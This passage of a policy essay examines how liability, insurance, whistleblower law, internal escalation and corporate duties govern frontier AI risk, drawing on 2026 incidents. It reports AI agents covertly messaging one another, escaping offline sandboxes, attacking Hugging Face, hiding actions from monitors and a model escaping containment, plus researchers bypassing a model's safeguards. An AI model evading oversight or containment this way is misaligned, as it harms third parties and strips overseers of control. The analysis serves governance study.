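No one sells the $2 trillion of cover a company would need for insurance to fill the gap. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every conceivable risk, so the warning doesn't show how much insurers could actually pay. It still counts against the view that insurers will supervise the worst dangers.

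Some insurers have been withdrawing from much smaller risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These matter most to ordinary businesses, since a shop's usual policy may no longer pay if its chatbot defames someone. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI.

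Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. They can pay for one burnt house because the neighbours' premiums cover it, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and they would all claim at once.

The developers have bought some insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though some of the paper's sources gave a lower figure. OpenAI now takes in that much revenue in less than three days. The paper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

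A few specialists now sell policies for AI errors and assess the system first, as supporters of this view hope insurers will. Insurers in general seem unlikely to inspect closely. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. Inspections cost money, and an insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding the risk. An exclusion leaves the company to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but then no outsider inspects its AI system.

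### Punitive damages, compulsory cover and government backstops

Weil anticipated that a company might not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

In the example above, $1.8 billion of the expected yearly harm goes unpaid. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. To close the gap, a court would have to award $18 billion in punitive damages after each such accident, because 10% of $18 billion is $1.8 billion, and a $200 billion company could pay that.

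However, the award would be 180 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more are likely to be constitutional. A multiple of nine would add only $90 million to the company's expected yearly costs. Many states also reserve punitive damages for malice or similar misconduct, a condition Weil would relax. The jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too low would cut the award by about the same factor. Finally, a lawsuit requires someone who has been harmed. Hugging Face suffered damage when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, but if a model were caught before it reached the internet, nobody would have grounds to sue.

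Weil would also require developers of dangerous models to carry liability insurance. If a law required $1 trillion of cover in the example, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the premium would include about $1 billion a year for this danger, half the expected harm. The amount of cover is hard to set. If insurers will not sell as much as the law requires, the requirement is in effect a ban, and an amount they will sell may leave most of the gap uncovered. A ban on models that nobody will insure might be wise, but insurers would then decide which models the public gets, based on how much risk they are willing to take.

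The American nuclear industry has another way to raise the money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators buy private insurance, now $500 million for each large plant. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about carelessness at other companies' plants. A similar pool would give Larkfield's four rivals a reason to object to its launch. But if each contribution were the same size, five AI companies could raise much less per accident than the operators of some 90 reactors.

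A government could promise to cover the rest. Doing so for free would protect victims but restore the subsidy to dangerous models. If the government instead charged each developer according to risk, officials would need to assess the models, which takes the same scarce expertise as direct regulation.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

The plaintiffs in the November suit built much of their case from things the defendants said voluntarily. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms, and Anthropic's warning about insurers. A lawyer who read the complaint might well advise a chief executive to be less candid. The effect could be worse inside a company, because a written warning helps prove that managers knew of a danger. At Larkfield, the tester who found the trick might be told to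 report it by phone instead of in writing.

Companies also face legal risks if they stay silent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, so a company cannot protect itself simply by sounding confident. Shareholders can also sue a company that hides a material risk. The pressure falls mainly on findings that nobody has required the company to publish, such as failed tests and near misses.

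In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, proposed that developers who submit to a certified private regulator should be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. He thinks case-by-case decisions by judges and juries are a slow and unpredictable way to govern a new technology. The arrangement could encourage companies to open their records, but a lenient certifier would leave victims with neither protection nor compensation.

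Aviation has a narrower solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A legislature could likewise stop claimants from using a near-miss report as evidence while still letting them obtain the underlying test results. Larkfield's tester could then report the nine failures without the report being used as evidence in court, and the families could still find out about them.

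The liability rule also matters here. In a negligence case, a memo showing that managers knew about the trick could decide the verdict. If Larkfield were liable no matter how careful it had been, the memo would matter much less, and the company would benefit more from an engineer who wrote down a problem in time for someone to fix it. But it would still have a reason to hide logs showing that the poisoner had used its model.

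## Do warnings reach the people who can stop the work?

All four views assume that someone with authority learns of a danger in time. Executives cannot delay a model, or directors veto it, over a problem that only a few engineers know about. Regulators and courts usually hear about it even later. OpenAI's 2026 incident is a good test of this assumption because staff noticed signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's models attacked an outsider.

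During those weeks, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) found ways to message one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and offline. About 700 of the agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Three accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published two of them, a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report with a fuller timeline. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

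### What staff knew, and who could have acted

| Date | Who knew what | Who could stop the work | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said whether this team could halt a training run | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and found a message board | Unclear; the on-call staff advised that stopping was not required | Who received the advice, and the reasons for it |
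| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service; the leaders in charge did not know about the message board | The response team, which took the service offline | Why the June finding had not reached the leaders |
| 7 July | Staff knew they had fixed the flaw behind the takeover | Whoever approved restarting the tests | Who that was and what evidence they saw |
| 19–21 July | Security staff, then executives, Hugging Face and the public | Responders, who began stopping the tests | When OpenAI's directors heard |

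The advice of 27 June is the hardest to understand because the on-call staff already knew that the agents were communicating through an internal service. One possible explanation is that hostile behaviour looks normal in a hacking test. An agent probing a network may seem to be doing its job, so the person on call has to notice that it is the wrong network. OpenAI has not given the staff's reasons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the report contained none of its employees' reasoning.

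It is also unclear who made the decision. If a manager considered the advice and agreed, the warning reached someone with the authority to stop the work who misjudged it, and a company would fix that with training or a stricter rule. If nobody above the on-call staff heard about it, the staff made the decision themselves by not passing the warning on, and a company would fix that with a duty to escalate.

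Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. The information was therefore lost among the incident responders, long before it could have reached a chief executive or a director.

This affected the restart, because the leaders saw only a break-in through a flaw in one piece of software. OpenAI closed the hole, told the software's maker and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Someone who had also known about the events of May and June would have seen agents that kept looking for a way out, and might have asked whether it was safe to test them at all.

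A response in May could also have changed the internal research model that later led the attack, because OpenAI was still training it. The company found afterwards that serious unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

OpenAI learned of the attack late but disclosed it quickly once staff knew what had happened. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the alert to the break-in the next day. It told the public on 21 July.

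OpenAI's technical report and its summary differ in how much the company admits. OpenAI wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have". It also admits weaknesses in escalation in the summary, but leaves the advice of 27 June out of the timeline there.

No outsider has publicly checked this part of the story. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. But the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, and the three did not see the company's report before it came out. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that they made some drafting choices so as not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper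 problem*, called the details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. For the question of who knew what, the limits matter more than the details, because the only evidence about the decisions in the table comes from the company that made them.

### The employees who wrote to executives

The New York Times reported that another warning did reach top executives. Two employees emailed them months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the story as carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months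 before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most come to nothing, so dismissing one that turned out to be right proves little. The reported reply is more damaging because it cites the schedule instead of disputing the danger. The employees had also identified a real gap, since OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not run on the tests behind the attack.

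OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. But these employees already had a channel, since their emails arrived and they got an answer.

The reporting does not name the executives who replied. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, says employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions and that Altman is not deeply involved. If the employees are right, Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved in decisions about how to test the models safely, though he has the final say on releases unless he delegates it.

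### What OpenAI's new rules would have changed

OpenAI is expanding its existing plan for safety incidents with a protocol for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate and the teams that must respond. It will also make clearer who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Much of this was still to come in August, and the technical report mostly describes the protocol in the future tense.

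The list of behaviours might have made the biggest difference. OpenAI plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, which closely match what the internal team saw in late May. With such a list, the team would only have had to recognise the message board as something to report, even if they didn't understand its significance.

A rule on restarts would have made a particular person responsible for the 7 July decision, but might not have changed it. An approver with the same information as the leaders of the July response would have seen a flaw and a repair, and would probably have approved the restart. The rule would be stronger if the approver first had to review every earlier alert about the same models. OpenAI has not said it will require this.

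By late August the 30-minute rule was already in force, and staff had to pause the activity unless they could show that a severe alert was false. In June they could apparently continue a test unless they had a reason to stop it. The rule would have made the alert of 27 June hard to dismiss, because the staff's own investigation had confirmed that the activity was real.

However, the rule might not have applied to the June alert, which came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. The rule covers the most severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning. Staff who saw the activity as part of a hacking test might also have marked the alert as a false positive in good faith. For the rule to work, staff must be barred from marking an alert as false if the agents did what it describes, even if the behaviour seems harmless.

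OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If staff had taken 30 minutes to check the alert, they could still have paused the tests most of a day before the breach. But the estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour it had just found, and the next incident may look different.

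The rule also depends on someone responding to the alert. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded. This would help if staff were asleep, but not if they were awake and wanted to avoid another costly interruption.

### Ways around a manager

An alert system is little help to an employee whose manager has heard the warning and rejected it, so companies and legislatures have created other ways to raise concerns.

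Anthropic employees can report noncompliance anonymously on an outside firm's website, from a personal device if they like. They can return with a password to add evidence or answer questions. Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board learns of them through its quarterly updates.

Quarterly updates can show directors a pattern of complaints, but they are too slow to stop a test. If OpenAI had used such a system and updated its board at the end of each calendar quarter, a report filed in late May would have reached directors on 30 June, 11 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report filed just after 30 June might not have reached them until 30 September.

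Anyone filing a noncompliance report also has to allege a breach of the policy. A member of the team that saw the message board in May would have had to work out which of the policy's promises had been broken. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives might have had the same difficulty, since they seem to have objected that the monitoring was inadequate, whether or not it followed the rules.

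California's Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe this and reports it to a superior, a colleague with the authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also send anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel a monthly update on the investigation.

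The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who maintains the testing software and notices the agents' messages might not. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of the law, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

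Senate Bill 53 does not protect employees who speak to a reporter, because newspapers are not on its list of recipients for protected reports. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act on a report.

These laws make it safer to give a warning, but they don't oblige an executive to agree with it. If the Times's account is right, the two employees needed to warn someone who was not responsible for the launch date, such as a member of the board's safety committee.

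### Whether strict thresholds tempt teams to understate results

Staff can also soften a warning before they send it. A safety policy with strict thresholds may encourage this, because an unwelcome test result can stop a launch or a training run.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that the safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed either of two high thresholds, it would have needed protections that Karnofsky thought it could achieve in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something with a similar effect. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. GovAI also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare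 a threshold crossed.

Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the penalty for warnings, so people writing a risk report can now call the risk high without automatically committing the company to a pause. He expects this to make it easier for them to be honest.

The opposing argument is that an honest report achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Karnofsky acknowledges the worry that flexible policies leave more room for "motivated reasoning". In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another thought the new policy was less safe because many people had seen the promise to pause above a threshold as the main point of such policies.

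A third commenter raised Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. That interest is a reason for caution about his case for looser rules. His account of the pressure is more credible because it is awkward for an employee to admit, although it also supports the change he wanted.

The dispute depends on how often staff would tell the truth under each policy and how often executives would act on it, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, and its rivals build ten dangerous models. Under a strict policy, their staff admit that six are dangerous, and the companies pause all six. Under a flexible policy, staff admit that all ten are dangerous, but executives pause only three. The strict policy stops twice as many dangerous models, even though staff understated the danger of four. The flexible policy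 would stop more only if executives paused at least seven, though it would give the public and regulators more accurate information however many they paused.

Anthropic's history suggests that the size of the penalty matters. In May 2025 the company adopted stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had acted on its doubts under a strict threshold, and the protections proved difficult but achievable. The pressure he describes came from thresholds that required protections he considered out of reach.

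A company could also keep strict thresholds and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed one. Staff could no longer avoid a pause just by softening their conclusion, although they would still influence which results the evaluator saw. Or the company could treat an unclear result as a crossing, much as OpenAI now treats an unresolved alert as a reason to pause. Larkfield's staff would then have to show that the model was safe enough, and any pressure from above would be over how much evidence that required.

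## Does a decision to stop hold when it interrupts the business?

A warning can reach someone with the authority to stop work and still achieve little if the company resumes as soon as the delay becomes expensive. In 2026 there were cases of developers stopping their own training, governments forcing a stop by restricting a model, and customers losing overnight a model they had built into their work.

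### What OpenAI's pause interrupted

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, after finding that agents had compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It later restored the service with tight restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this shutdown.

Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause. The company was still selling its existing models, so the pause put future income at risk without cutting off current income.

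Researchers also found other uses for the computing power. On 7 August OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems because of its suspected hacking ability. Over the following week, the share of GPUs (the chips that train models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers assigned 17.2% more GPUs to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use across those workloads fell by only about 2%.

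This may help explain why the restriction held. An idle chip still costs money, so a company loses less by stopping one model if it can use the chips for another. But the same flexibility limits how much a stop improves safety, because a company could pause its most dangerous model and train the next most dangerous one faster.

OpenAI called the cost of its new security work "great" but gave no figure. The only public estimate is for a different cost, the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack. Experts told Fortune in early August that it had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about one to three hours.

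The 20% overhead for monitoring could cost far more over time, adding $20 million every year if the monitored models use $100 million of computing a year. Launching a model two weeks late would also cost about $38 million if the model would earn $1 billion a year, and possibly much more if customers choose a rival in the meantime.

### The September pause and the missing restart date

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended and had still not started on 26 August. Eight days later, the company released Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from OpenAI's largest-ever training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs. That was probably a different run, since OpenAI could hardly have started and finished the delayed one in eight days.

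OpenAI had to stop again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the most severe class, OpenAI's 30-minute rule required staff to pause the run about two hours sooner.

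No executive seems to have blocked the shutdown. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that it had worked. A company that wants its shutdowns to work therefore has to test the switch and have someone check that the run has ended.

On 25 September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement. It did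 not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to train a replacement from scratch.

It is unclear when the largest planned run went ahead. Reuters gave the October date for OpenAI's most advanced models in general, which may not include that run.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met its condition for resuming. METR and Redwood Research disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but Reuters reported that neither had verified the fixes.

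The second pause is the best sign that commercial pressure did not decide everything. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns, even though the company's annual developer conference was the next day and launching the model there would have brought publicity. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

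In mid-August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported Anthropic's position that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions that each company made as it went along.

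These cases show that a developer can stop expensive work for a few weeks while it keeps selling older models and its closest rival is also slowing down. None shows that a company would keep a model off the market for six months while a competitor took its customers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A refusal is a better test than a pause of whether a decision will hold. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a supplier from military contracts.

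Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Nolan recounts that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the two rulings can coexist because they concern parallel designations under different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

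The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This matters to other developers too, because any company that can restrict a model after selling it has a similar ability. A safety regulator would want the developer to keep that ability, while a general may worry that the developer could use it during an operation.

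Anthropic was still in open conflict with the government in late October, eight months after the president's order, so its refusal has lasted much longer than any known training pause. How much the refusal has hurt the company is harder to judge. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, but that warning doesn't establish how many customers have left.

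### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government's next action against Anthropic affected far more customers. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. 9to5Mac reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

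| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it for everyone | Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | The government clears more than 100 US institutions to use it |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
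| 1 July | Access returns on Anthropic's own services; cloud platforms are to follow | Access returns for approved US organisations; talks continue on other partners |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department relied on its powers to place interim controls on technologies essential to national security and to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Congress had passed no law for withdrawing dangerous AI models, but the department achieved much the same result through export law.

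The concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied with a marginal risk argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce danger. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's reasoning. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

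Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* likewise took the lack of a set approval process as the main lesson of the episode.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a 19-day suspension with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Customers that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had reason to test it again in July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

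### Penalties for refusing and for releasing

In February the government punished Anthropic for keeping a limit on its models. In June it restricted the company because it believed someone had found a way around one of its limits. A developer therefore can't avoid interruption just by being stricter or more accommodating.

The two risks may also differ greatly in size. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, earns $1 billion a year, including $100 million from a defence ministry that wants it to remove a safeguard. If Larkfield refuses, it loses $100 million a year. If it agrees, the government may later judge its models unsafe and order it to withdraw them all. A 19-day withdrawal would cost about $52 million in revenue.

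Even if that withdrawal were certain to happen every year, Larkfield would lose less money by removing the safeguard. Unless customers left for good, the withdrawal would have to last about 37 days to cost as much as the contract is worth. Fear of a forced stop is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to consider the public. It works best when a safeguard costs little to keep or a stop is likely to be long.

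Executives also can't easily predict when officials will act. Condon reported that in September, three months after the order against Fable 5, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The European Commission can now restrict a model too, under a different law and for different reasons.

### A bank loses its model overnight

In June the easiest fallback for many customers was another Anthropic model, because the order covered only two models. Switching models would not have helped a federal agency in February, when the president's instruction covered all of the company's technology. A business that wants protection against both kinds of order needs a second supplier, or a model with published weights that it runs on its own machines and that nobody can withdraw.

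Vesterby, an invented Danish bank, uses Larkfield's model to check 6,000 suspicious payments a day. The model settles 5,000 of them and passes 1,000 to the bank's 40 reviewers, who work in shifts around the clock and can handle at most 2,400 a day. At 11 one night, a government orders Larkfield to withdraw the model, and it stays unavailable for 19 days.

Without the model, unchecked payments build up at 3,600 a day. A rival's model would pass the reviewers 1,200 payments a day instead of 1,000, and they could manage the increase. Assuming any working model can process the backlog almost at once and leave only the difficult cases for people, Vesterby's recovery time depends on what it did beforehand.

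| What Vesterby does | Most payments waiting | When it clears the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in 4 hours to a rival's model it has already tested | 600 | About 5:30 the next morning |
| Spends 10 days finding, testing and approving a rival's model | 36,000 | Day 16 |
| Reviews payments by hand until Larkfield's model returns | 68,400 | About day 27 |

Almost all of the difference between the first two rows comes from work that Vesterby could have done before the shutdown. Vesterby needs a signed contract with the rival, software that can send requests to either model, and recent results for the rival's model on the bank's own cases. It should also reserve capacity with the rival, because Larkfield's other customers may all turn to the same company that night.

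Manual review still matters because the fallback model may fail, or the order to stop may cover both models. Reviewers cannot check every payment, so the bank has to decide in advance which ones to check, perhaps starting with the largest. It must also decide whether to hold or release the rest, since holding them ties up honest customers' money and releasing them lets some fraud through.

A written procedure may not work when it is needed. If reviewers have grown used to the model and can each check only 30 payments a day instead of 60, the backlog grows by 4,800 a day. Vesterby would discover this beforehand by switching the model off for a morning twice a year.

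### What a contract and a regulator can add

A contract can require the developer to give notice before it withdraws a model, keep an older version running, refund unused fees and help the customer move to a replacement. It can also give the customer time to test a model whose safeguards have changed. But no contract entitles a developer to ignore a government order. If an order takes effect in 90 minutes, the developer can't give the 90 days' notice it promised.

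Customers may have legal duties of their own. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company whose tools use a restricted model may need controls to keep foreign employees and contractors from using the model, even indirectly. A bank with an international workforce would need a list of every internal program that sends requests to the model, and many businesses don't have one.

Financial firms in the European Union must already do much of this planning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers their technology suppliers, and a model supplied over the internet would usually fall within it. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier, including alternatives. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. The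 firm must also test its continuity plans at least once a year, and it remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when a supplier fails.

The transition period would protect Vesterby if Larkfield ended the contract for commercial reasons, but it wouldn't help on the night of the order. The rules on alternatives and testing are more useful in that case, though a bank could satisfy them on paper with a plan to find another supplier within ten days.

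Customers' preparations also affect whether the developer dares to stop. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive learns that the trick for getting her model to help with a toxic chemical is spreading online. Withdrawing the model would mean a difficult night for customers with tested fallbacks, but without them thousands of businesses may spend weeks recovering, which would give her a respectable reason to leave a dangerous model running. She could find out how prepared her customers are by announcing a drill and switching them all to an older model for an hour.

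## Can directors and executives be held personally liable?

If Larkfield's chief executive leaves a dangerous model running and a poisoner uses it, the company may owe the victims' families billions. Its shareholders bear that loss. The law allows them to try to recover some of it from the people who made or supervised the decision, but they rarely succeed.

Victims can sue an executive directly over his own conduct, as the Raines are suing Altman. Shareholders can sue directors and executives on the company's behalf for breaching their duties to it. Any money won in this kind of case, called a derivative suit, goes to the company, and a victim who owns no shares cannot bring one. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law defines the duties their directors and executives owe.

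### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty of oversight dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its reports.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that both routes to liability require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it failed.

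Shareholders had more success in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) lists the lack of any board committee on food safety among the allegations that persuaded the court. Blue Bell's business depended on safe food, so the court expected the directors themselves to try to monitor food safety. Lawyers now call a risk of this kind "mission critical".

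Delaware's main business court, the Court of Chancery, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes. According to Meson, a corporate lawyer, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The court let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors settled for $237.5 million.

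In January 2023 the same court held for the first time that officers also owe a duty of oversight. It let shareholders proceed with a claim that McDonald's head of human resources had ignored warnings about workplace misconduct, according to *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty* (Micheletti, 2023). Five weeks later it dismissed the claim against the directors, who had taken steps to address the problem (Jaeger, 2023).

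An officer's duty generally covers only their own area. At an AI company, the head of safety would have to report serious warnings about the models to the chief executive or the board, while the finance chief would have the same duty for warnings about the accounts.

### Why a charter can excuse carelessness but not disloyalty

Directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, including gross negligence, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. Delaware allows this because few people would join a board for a modest fee if they could lose their house over one badly judged decision, and those who did join might refuse every risk.

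A company's charter cannot protect directors from personal liability for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who knowingly neglects her duties is no longer trying to serve the company, so the reason for protecting honest mistakes does not apply. Courts treat an oversight failure as disloyalty for this purpose, so shareholders must prove what the directors knew.

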